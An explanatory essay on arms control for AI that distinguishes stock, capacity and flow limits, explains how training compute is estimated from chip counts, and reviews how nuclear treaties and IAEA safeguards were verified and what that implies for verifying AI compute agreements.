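# Limits on stockpiles and limits on use in arms control for AI

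## What an arms control limit can apply to

In arms control, states agree to restrict their own weapons or what they do with them. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) defines it broadly, to include limits on research, development, production, fielding and use in battle. In the best-known arms control treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, capped things an inspector could count, such as missile launchers and warheads. Researchers have since proposed agreements for artificial intelligence because they worry that the most capable systems could help people build weapons of mass destruction or escape human control. Many of these proposals limit an activity, for example by capping how much computation a developer may use to build one system or restricting what the processors in a data centre may work on.

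Anyone drafting an AI agreement must decide early whether to limit what states hold or what they do with it, and the choice will favour some parties over others. Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003), in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a United Nations handbook of arms control terms, observe that states usually prefer to limit the arms and activities in which somebody else has the advantage. They also record a long-standing complaint that rivals may respond to arms limits by moving their efforts into whatever the agreement leaves out.

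### Stock, capacity and flow

A *stock limit* is a ceiling on how much of something a party may hold at any one time. Examples include a rule that a farm may store no more than 1,000 litres of diesel and a treaty ceiling on deployed warheads (those ready for launch). An inspector can check either limit by visiting and measuring or counting what is there. The diesel limit applies regardless of how the owner got the fuel or what it is for.

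A *flow limit* is a ceiling or ban on activity over a period. The same farm might be allowed to draw a million litres from the river between May and September. An inspector cannot tell from one visit whether the farmer has complied, because the limit applies to the total drawn over the season. In nuclear arms control, a ban on test explosions is a flow limit set at zero.

A *capacity limit* caps the equipment that determines how fast an activity can go. For the farm, it would cap the size of the pump, and for a nuclear programme, the number of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can count centrifuges as they count warheads, which are dangerous in themselves, but centrifuges matter because of how much uranium they can enrich each month.

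A stock limit on AI chips caps the number a state owns, while a capacity limit caps the combined speed of a cluster, which is a group of chips wired together to work on one job. If the owner replaces old chips with the same number of faster ones, capacity rises but the count doesn't change. Analysts therefore often convert different chips into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

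### Limits in peacetime and bans on use in war

"Limiting use" can also have an older, quite different meaning, which is banning the use of a weapon in war. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states renounced the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but they did not give up making or storing gas. Lamberth and Scharre recount that before ratifying, the United Kingdom, France and the Soviet Union each declared that the agreement would stop binding them if any other country broke it. Under those terms, a government has good reason to keep a stockpile for retaliation, so a ban on use in war can coexist with very large stockpiles.

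Wartime bans are also fragile. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. An accident can be enough to set off these violations. Britain and Germany at first refrained from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. That restraint ended after German bombers strayed off target in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre say one advantage of the US–Soviet nuclear treaties was that they limited development and production in peacetime and did not restrict wartime use.

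A cap on the computation that goes into an AI system belongs with the peacetime limits. It would apply in buildings that inspectors could in principle visit, and no commander would have to follow it in combat. The poor record of wartime bans is therefore weak evidence against such a cap. That record is much more relevant to proposals to ban particular military applications of AI, which armies would have to obey during a war.

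### Structural and operational arms control

*Toward a Conceptual Framework for Operational Arms Control in Europe's Central Region* (Davis, 1988), written for the US Defense Department, draws a similar distinction for the conventional forces of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. *Structural* arms control limits the size and composition of forces. *Operational* arms control regulates their activities and readiness to fight, including how they train and exercise, where they are stationed, and where they keep their equipment. Davis acknowledged that the categories overlap. A limit on the ratio of active to reserve units, for example, could belong to either.

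Structural and operational limits correspond only loosely to limits on stocks and flows. Structural limits include most ceilings on stocks and capacity, but also limits on the types of weapon a state may have. Operational limits include flow limits, such as a cap on exercises per year, but also rules on where troops may be stationed, which don't limit a flow.

Davis is still worth reading for his argument about how the two kinds of limit depend on each other. He thought governments had understated the value of operational measures by treating them as gestures to build confidence. Limits on readiness could make a surprise attack slower to prepare and riskier to launch, even if neither side gave up any weapons. But he did not want such limits adopted on their own. NATO had fewer forces and relied more on keeping them ready, so a readiness limit that looked even-handed might hurt it. He also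 worried that the Soviet Union could benefit politically from an operational agreement while keeping its lead in numbers, which he regarded as NATO's central problem.

His remedy combined the two by capping the number of units in each of several categories of readiness. He wanted the tightest rules on small-unit training, at the battalion level, because that was the slow step, and an army with well-trained battalions could run its large exercises quickly. He also suggested a ceiling on the number of men each side drafted per year, a flow limit meant to make the readiness limits harder to evade.

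Davis conceded that readiness would be difficult to verify, but argued that governments should weigh the danger of imperfect checks against the danger of having no limit at all. The same test is fair for AI, where the effect of a rule about what chips may do will depend on whether states have equal or very unequal holdings.

### Chips, weights, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built to do many calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and other firms design. Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit. An ordinary computer's central processor is far slower at this work.

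The chips work on a *model*, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Most of these numbers are the *model weights*, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Training* sets the weights. The chips feed the model examples, typically text broken into short pieces called tokens, compare its predictions with what came next, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across trillions of tokens. A *training run* is one such computation from start to finish, and it produces a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy.

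*Inference* means running a trained model, with its weights fixed, to produce outputs. Chips perform inference when a chatbot answers a question or a software agent writes code. Training is often the most computation-intensive part of building a model, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from USCC, a commission of the US Congress. But inference continues for as long as people use the model.

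The same chips can be used for training and inference, and some training includes inference. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and most of the computation in its training was inference. *Training compute thresholds*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives figures of about 5.4 × 10^13 arithmetic operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it.

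### From a number of chips to an amount of computation

The unit for this work is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measures a total. *FLOP/s*, operations per second, measures a rate. One formula connects a stock of chips to the flow of computation that comes out of it:

total computation = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × time

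The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give AI developers this formula as one way to estimate the size of their training runs.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, or a thousand trillion operations per second, so 100,000 of them have a combined peak of about 10^20 FLOP/s. If they achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, then over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) they perform roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

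A cluster of this size already exists. xAI's installation in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10^26 FLOP. The group's trend line pointed to about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

The share of peak speed is the least certain of the four quantities. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. The Joint Research Centre puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, while Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, gives 30% to 50% for large runs. Across the wider range, the same 100,000 chips would perform between 1.6 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

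The peak speed of 10^15 operations per second assumes that the chip stores each number in 16 bits. With 8-bit numbers, it does about twice as many operations per second, but each is less precise. The European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer who switches to 8-bit arithmetic can roughly double the reported total using the same chips for the same amount of time.

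The formula is still accurate enough to be useful. For many language models, multiplying the number of weights in use by the number of training tokens and then by six gives an independent estimate of the total. The Joint Research Centre compared the two methods on models whose developers had published the details and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. For example, the second method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s, which would need about 67 days to do that much work at 40% of peak speed. That is within the two to four months that the Centre gives as the normal length of a leading run.

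The difference that matters more for arms control is what an outsider needs to know. The first method mostly requires knowing the number and type of chips used and how long they ran, while the second requires details of the model and its training data that companies guard closely.

The formula also shows why capping a rate differs from capping a running total. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that an agreement could set its threshold in FLOP/s or in FLOP. The first is a capacity limit and the second is a flow limit. If an agreement held every cluster to an achieved speed of 10^19 FLOP/s, a quarter of the speed in the example, a developer could still perform the same 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but the run would take 360 days.

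Under a rate cap, developers can make up for having fewer chips by training a model for longer. How much they can gain this way depends on how long they are willing to train one model, and the Joint Research Centre reports a common view that runs are unlikely ever to last more than a year. If that holds, a rate cap also roughly limits the total computation used to train a model, but it would no longer do so if developers learned to spread one run over several years.

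Inspectors also need different evidence to check the two caps. An inspector who arrives at a data centre on day 60 can work out how fast the cluster can run, but needs a trustworthy record of the previous 59 days to learn how much computation has gone into a particular model.

### What the count leaves open

A state's stock of chips limits how much computation it can do in a given time. A state with 10,000 H100s would need 900 days for the training run that took 100,000 of them 90 days, however it scheduled the work. But the number of chips doesn't show what they are used for. Over a full year at 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s produce about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The owner could use that for four training runs of the size in the example, for one run four times as large, or for answering customers' questions all year without training anything.

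Hardware measurements do not necessarily close this gap. The Joint Research Centre warns that chip usage figures capture all the computation performed but cannot show which task particular operations were for. If a chip trains one model while running another, the standard usage reading does not separate the two.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes *verification* as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. The kind of limit determines what a verifier has to look at. The two superpowers used satellites and on-site inspections to check ceilings on nuclear weapons, while nuclear test bans rely mainly on sensors that detect explosions from far away (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

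For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* treats verifying the amount of computing power separately from verifying its allocation to training or inference. An inventory can establish the amount, but verifying the allocation requires evidence of what the chips did while running. Baker and colleagues divide this second task into confirming that an operator's declared uses took place as described and confirming that there were no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres.

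## How nuclear treaties counted launchers and warheads

The US–Russian nuclear treaties mostly limited launchers (the silos, submarine tubes and vehicles that fire missiles) and the warheads deployed on missiles. Each government could keep as many warheads in storage as it liked, so the treaties did not cap the total number of nuclear weapons a country could own. Negotiators picked items that the other side could check, and the counts became more exact once both governments accepted foreign inspectors on their bases.

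### SALT I and the view from space

The first of these agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department account, records that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of negotiation. One limited missile defences, and the other, the Interim Agreement, froze launchers for long-range missiles. Under the Interim Agreement, neither side would start new silos, and each would limit its submarine launchers to the number in service or under construction on the day of signing, plus any built as one-for-one replacements for older launchers.

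Baker reports that Soviet negotiators had refused inspections because they feared espionage. The two governments relied instead on "national technical means", the treaty term for satellites, radar and other equipment that a state uses to watch from a distance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide weapons from it.

Satellites could count launchers because they were large and slow to build. A silo for an intercontinental missile takes months to construct, and a missile submarine spends a long time in a shipyard before it goes to sea. But satellites could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, and by 1972 some missiles could carry several, each aimed at a different target. The Interim Agreement put no limit on warheads and let both sides modernise their missiles. A country with 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos could replace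 them with three-warhead missiles, tripling its warheads to 3,000 without breaking the freeze.

### The INF Treaty's ceiling of zero

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Baker cites a US intelligence statement that they eliminated more than 2,600 of them.

A limit of zero is the easiest stock limit to check, because finding a single missile proves a violation. Under a ceiling of 500, an inspector who finds a missile also needs to know how many others there are. Flight tests also made violations of a ban easier to detect. A country that wanted to develop a banned missile, or keep an old one reliable, would have had to fly it at banned ranges, where the other side's radar could track it.

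The INF Treaty was also the first in this series with on-site inspections. Under it and the later START I, American and Soviet monitors lived beside a few missile assembly plants in each other's countries. They stayed outside the plants, where they watched the fences and gates continuously and checked any outgoing load large enough to hold a banned missile. They usually checked loads by looking and measuring, and used an X-ray scanner when necessary.

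### START I and warheads by missile type

START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons and added a limit on warheads. The text in the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* allows each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with at most 4,900 of those warheads on missiles. The parties had seven years to meet these limits, with higher interim limits after three and five years.

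The parties agreed to count every deployed launcher as holding a missile, even if it was empty, and every missile of a given type as carrying the number of warheads listed for that type in a shared database. A side with 50 silos for a type listed at ten warheads had therefore used 500 of its 6,000 permitted warheads. Inspectors did not need to establish each missile's exact load to work out the total.

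A new type of missile had no listed number, so the parties based one on its flight tests. In general, it counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles that it had released in a test. A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects a single warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. Simulated releases counted as well. Each side therefore needed to see the other's flight-test data. The treaty banned encryption and other practices that would hide these data, with 11 exceptions a year.

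For bombers, the negotiators agreed on set warhead counts. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones as eight. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

The treaty also limited how far each side could lower its count by taking warheads off its missiles, since it could later put them back. The limit was 1,250 warheads in total. If a side removed more than two from each missile of a type, it had to destroy the platforms that had held the reentry vehicles and fit new ones, so that reversing the cut would take more than retrieving warheads from storage.

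### New START and the count of actual warheads

A ceiling means little without rules like these. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set lower limits for the United States and Russia but added no verification measures, and the limits formally applied for a single day. According to Baker, US intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once START I ended.

New START, signed in 2010, restored the machinery in a simpler form. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, to give it the first part of its formal title, has three ceilings, which each side had to meet within seven years:

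- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers, as counted under the treaty's rules
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

For missiles, the parties dropped the listed numbers and counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile, so they no longer needed flight-test data to check the limits. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator, recalled that the treaty still had them exchange some of these data because certain senators insisted on it.

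Each side first declared its weapons and their locations in a database and gave individual items unique identifiers, such as serial numbers. It then notified the other side of any changes. Inspectors visited a base and compared what they found with the base's entry. To count warheads, they looked at the open front end of a missile, draped in a soft cover that showed how many objects were there but hid their design.

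Baker explains why detailed declarations help even when a government is willing to lie. If Russia reported only a national total, the United States would need to know about many bases to prove the total false. If Russia reported a figure for each base, a visit to one base could be enough to expose a lie. Random inspections also make cheating riskier. If one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead and inspectors opened ten missiles a year at random, they would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one violation in the first year and 88% within two.

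The treaty's main articles grant the right to inspect but don't specify how often. The encyclopedia article *New START* gives a limit of 18 inspections a year, within the range of 10 to 28 that Baker reports for annual quotas in the treaties with inspections. Some inspections were at missile, submarine and air bases, and others were at sites for stored or converted weapons. Inspectors went only to sites that the host currently declared or had declared in the past. Each side relied on satellites and spies to find secret sites, which the treaty made easier by restricting where weapons could be. For example, deployed land-based launchers had to stay at missile bases, and a missile in transit between sites had to arrive within 30 days.

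### Bombers and stored warheads

New START's simplest and least accurate rule counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead. Sixty American bombers carrying ten nuclear cruise missiles each would have counted as 600 warheads under START I but counted as 60 under New START. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that because of this rule the treaty might not require any cut in deployed warheads. The rule had a practical reason, since neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers and counting the weapons on board would have given a total near zero.

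The larger omission was warheads in storage. The treaty's text includes no reason for leaving them out, but stored warheads are hard to verify. A warhead is small enough to move by truck and keep in a bunker, hidden from satellites. Inspectors would have to confirm that a closed container held a real warhead without learning how the warhead worked.

Stored weapons could undermine the count, for example if a party reloaded a launcher with a spare missile after firing the first. The 800 ceiling limited the number of spare launchers, and the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that this made spare missiles less important. The parties also banned systems designed for rapid reloading.

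The other possibility was to "upload", or put stored warheads onto deployed missiles that had room for more. If a country had 400 missiles, each carrying one warhead but able to carry three, it could add 800 warheads without building a new launcher. New START limited how many warheads each side had ready, but it did much less to lengthen *breakout time*, the time a party needs to reach a forbidden result once it stops complying.

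### The end of New START

Both countries suspended inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, long before the treaty ended. Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty during its invasion of Ukraine. In March 2023, a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*).

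The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits informally for a year. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and urged a new one instead, DW (2026) reported. A week later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

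At the time, officials and experts worried mostly about the weapons the treaty had not counted. Thomas DiNanno, the senior US arms control official, complained that New START had left out Russia's larger stock of tactical, or battlefield, weapons. He also said the United States had "non-deployed nuclear capacity" to draw on. Gottemoeller warned the Senate that if the United States began deploying more warheads, Russia could load extra warheads onto its missiles faster. Each side can still count the other's silos and submarines from space, but neither can now send inspectors to open a missile and count its warheads.

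No replacement is in sight. On 19 November 2026, after a summit in Shenzhen, the United States, Russia and China announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026), and they set no timetable for the dialogue (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China had previously refused to negotiate until the other two made deep cuts. Xi Jinping did not repeat that condition in a statement before the meeting, so China may now be slightly more willing to negotiate.

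### Why missiles and launchers could be counted

Missiles, silos and bombers are separate objects, so two honest people will count the same number once they agree on what a unit is. Defining the unit still took some drafting. For missiles stored in pieces, for example, the parties agreed to count the first stage as the missile.

They also last for decades, and their numbers change slowly. Between START I's first deadline and its last, the ceiling on deployed missiles and bombers fell by 500 over four years. That is about ten a month, or roughly half a percent of the total, so a day-old count would still be almost exactly right. Building up was slow as well. START I counted a new silo once builders had poured its concrete, or 12 months after digging began if that came sooner. Because so little changed from week to week, the parties could keep the count current with occasional visits and regular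 notifications.

The weapons were large enough to see, but the treaties did a lot to keep them visible. The parties banned deliberate concealment and required some types of weapon to look different from others. At times a host country had to open a roof so that satellites could see inside. Vehicle-mounted missiles were harder to track because they moved, and START I set a separate, lower limit of 1,100 warheads for them.

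Civilians have almost no use for intercontinental missiles, so the treaties could count every one, whatever their owners intended, with little harm to the economy. Bombers were harder to handle because air forces also use them for conventional bombing. New START therefore required that nuclear and conventional versions of the same bomber be distinguishable and generally be kept at separate air bases.

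The count also did not have to be perfect. If a country with 700 deployed missiles and bombers hid ten more, its force would be 1.4% larger, which would hardly change the balance between two arsenals of that size.

### The record and its bearing on AI

Baker reviewed how well verification had worked and found no known major failure in the three treaties with extensive inspections: INF, START I and New START. The only accusation of serious secret cheating under these treaties came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States said Russia had tested a missile that the treaty banned. The United States eventually withdrew from the treaty.

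US intelligence accounts suggest that Russia started developing the missile about five years before the accusation. Baker still tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate. The missile may not have been recognisable as a violation until late in its testing, and five years after the accusation Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100.

Neither country appears to have tried the most serious violation, which would have been to keep far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed. Baker points out that the system is therefore untested against it. The lack of attempts is some evidence that both governments expected to be caught, but it could also mean that neither much wanted a larger arsenal. One known case of cheating is far too little evidence to estimate how often inspectors would catch a determined government.

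These treaties also had unusually strong verification. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how much access inspectors had and whether inspections were automatic. START I scored highest, at 59, followed by New START at 57 and INF at 54. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has many parties and no agreed verification system, scored 19. The exact scores aren't very reliable, because the team worked over two days and chose its own weights. The paper's explanation for the high scores is more useful. It says the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand access from each other. An AI agreement among many states, or between states with very unequal computing power, might lack that symmetry.

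In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) caution that AI researchers tend to conflate an international agency's checks on civilian nuclear programmes with rival states' checks on each other's weapons. They also think the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, and expect the same for AI.

Baker expresses "qualified optimism" about AI, arguing that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control. This conclusion covers only rules on training AI models with very large numbers of specialised chips, and it relies on features built into the chips to show whether a developer has complied. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.

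That preparation would mainly require engineers to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data and software, and states to set up a limited verification system early, with the authority to expand it later. Nuclear verification set a precedent by expanding in stages, from satellites alone under SALT I to inspections of intermediate-range missiles and then of long-range ones.

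Much of the accounting could carry over to AI chips. In a scheme Baker sketches, each chip has a unique identifier and its owner declares where it is. Inspectors pick identifiers at random and ask to see the chips. Because only a few companies can make advanced chips, inspectors could also watch for undeclared production at the factories.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Enriching uranium for weapons scatters particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and Baker knows of no equivalent for AI. Nuclear inspectors also never had to judge compliance by examining software or computer hardware. Baker thinks an accurate chip count would help verify some AI agreements but would not be sufficient.

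## Treaties that limited activity instead of numbers

While American and Soviet negotiators argued over launchers, they and others also drafted rules on what states could do with nuclear technology. These rules banned some test explosions and capped the size of others. They also let states without nuclear weapons hold as much uranium and plutonium as they liked, provided none of it went into weapons. A limit on AI training is more like these rules than a warhead ceiling, since developers would keep their chips and give up only certain uses of them. The rules worked best where outsiders could measure the activity themselves.

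### Test bans and the dispute over inspections

A government that designs a new warhead usually wants to explode one before relying on it, so a test ban slows the development of new weapons without removing any from the stockpile. By 1960, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban. Monitoring stations abroad could detect most explosions in the air or underwater. Underground tests were harder to identify because, as Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*, seismologists could not always tell one from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

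The two sides argued for years over how many inspections to allow. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three a year in August 1960, compared with the 20 suggested by the United States, and withdrew the offer in November 1961. Nikita Khrushchev accepted inspections again in a letter to John F. Kennedy on 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By February 1963, the Americans had come down to seven, but the Soviets would not go above three. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Khrushchev regarded more than three as close to spying, and that Kennedy's officials disagreed among themselves about how many they needed.

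Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. If stations recorded 50 unexplained tremors in a year, three visits would cover 6% of them and seven would cover 14%. Inspectors would have started with the most suspicious events, but a government with one small test to hide might have thought it could avoid detection with either number of visits.

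The negotiators sidestepped the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for inspections, and after 12 days of talks in Moscow the parties agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Weapons designers kept testing underground, more often than before, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Critics of arms limits warn about this kind of shift.

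### The 150-kiloton threshold

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Monitors had to estimate the size of each explosion, which is much harder than detecting it.

Analysts estimated the yield of a nuclear test from the strength of its seismic waves. Seismic magnitude typically rises by about three-quarters of a unit for every tenfold increase in yield, so a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. If the rock at a test site carries waves so well that every explosion registers 0.3 units too high, an analyst who does not correct for this will overestimate the yield by a factor of about 2.5, and a legal test of 150 kilotons will look like one of nearly 380.

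American analysts made this kind of mistake. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) concluded that they had overestimated Soviet yields by failing to allow for geological differences between the two countries' test sites, which led to false accusations of cheating. The accusations mattered politically because the US Senate had not yet approved the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) used alleged Soviet violations to argue against it.

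The negotiators had foreseen some of this trouble. According to Wikipedia's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, they understood that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. They also saw that monitors would need to know details such as the density of the rock and the depth of the water table, which change the seismic signal.

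*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes CORRTEX, the alternative that the US government favoured. Technicians bury a cable beside the explosive and measure how fast the shock wave crushes it. This gives a more direct reading of the yield, but the host has to let foreigners onto its test site. In 1988, each superpower allowed the other to measure one of its tests in this way. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with the treaty's ratification in December 1990, 16 years after the signing. Under the final rules, the parties could measure any test planned at more than 50 kilotons, well below the limit.

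The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set the limit at zero, so monitors would only have to show that a nuclear explosion had taken place. Their network of about 300 sensor stations picks up the waves and airborne particles that tests produce. It detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017, and Baker found no known major failure in its record. However, every such network becomes unreliable below some explosion size, and governments have to decide how much a very small secret test would matter.

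The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. 44 named states must ratify it first, and Wikipedia's article on the treaty lists nine that have not, including the United States, Russia and China. Until they do, nobody can use the on-site inspections that the treaty provides for.

### Accounting for nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept checks, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty does not cap how much uranium or plutonium these states may hold for civilian purposes, but it forbids them to divert any of it to weapons, in effect setting a limit of zero on that use.

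Inspectors look for diversion much as an auditor looks for missing cash. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA gives the basic equation, which in plain words is:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the *book inventory*, or what the plant should have. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships out 950 kg. Its books show 250 kg. If the staff then measure everything on site and find only 247 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for.

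Whether a discrepancy is alarming depends on the kind of plant. At a site that handles sealed items, such as finished fuel assemblies, it should be zero, and any other figure should be investigated. At a plant that processes powders and liquids, material sticks in the pipes and every measurement has some error, so the IAEA expects a discrepancy. It can even be negative, as if the plant had gained material.

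The agency judges whether a loss is large enough to matter by comparing it with a *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. The 3 kg in the example is less than half of a significant quantity, but at a larger plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an overall measurement uncertainty of 0.3%, the uncertainty would be 24 kg, or three significant quantities.

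A thief could exploit this by taking a little at a time, so the loss looks like measurement error. The IAEA calls this *protracted diversion*. One defence is to add up the discrepancies over several years, because random errors tend to cancel out while a steady theft accumulates. Other tricks the agency lists include falsifying shipping records, substituting dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another site during an inspection.

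Inspectors also have to detect missing material in time to respond. Their *timeliness goals* are based on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Plutonium metal therefore needs far more frequent checks than reactor fuel.

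The worst failure of safeguards involved undeclared sites. Inspectors concentrated on declared sites, and Baker reports that they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon while under inspection. In response, the IAEA drew up the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and much easier access to suspect sites in the states that accept it. Baker found no known major failure where this stronger system applied.

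### The Iran deal and breakout time

In July 2015, Iran reached an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union that combined limits on stocks, capacity and activity. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015) gives the main terms:

- a stockpile of no more than 300 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%, down from about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium, for 15 years
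- no more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the first-generation IR-1 type, for ten years
- no enrichment above 3.67%, for 15 years

The negotiators designed the limits on enrichment to keep Iran's breakout time, here the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, at a year or more. A rough calculation shows why they needed to limit both stock and capacity. Making a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. An IR-1 centrifuge does roughly 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them could do about 4,550 units a year, and Iran would need about 14 months. If it fed in the permitted 300 kg of enriched uranium first, it would need about 12 months.

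If Iran had accepted the limit of 5,060 centrifuges but kept its 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium, it could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about three months, because enriching uranium to 3.67% already takes most of the total effort. It would also have needed about three months if it had cut the stockpile to 300 kg but run all 19,000 centrifuges that the Office of Senator Manchin's *Overview of the Iran Deal* gives as the earlier total. Neither limit alone would have brought that time close to a year.

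Iran might still have built a secret plant, so the monitoring extended beyond the enrichment halls. The Luxembourg Forum lists 25 years of checks on uranium ore processing, along with surveillance of rotor tubes and bellows, two of the main parts of a centrifuge. To avoid detection, a secret plant would have needed hidden supplies of both ore and centrifuges.

Iran complied at first. By January 2016, the IAEA had certified that the country had eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The deal then broke down for political reasons. The United States withdrew in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, mostly in the open, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States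 bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the UN sanctions lifted under the deal resumed that September.

### Advance notice of military exercises

The Vienna Document is a political commitment among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), mostly to give warning of activities by their conventional armed forces. The states worry that a large exercise could be cover for an attack. Under the 1999 text (OSCE, 2005), a state gives 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 9,000 troops and invites foreign observers if the number reaches 13,000. Thresholds for tanks and artillery also apply.

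The document also contains some true flow limits. A state may hold only one exercise of more than 40,000 troops in three years, and at most six a year with 13,000 to 40,000. Other states can send inspectors to check compliance, but no state has to accept more than three inspections a year, the same number Khrushchev had offered.

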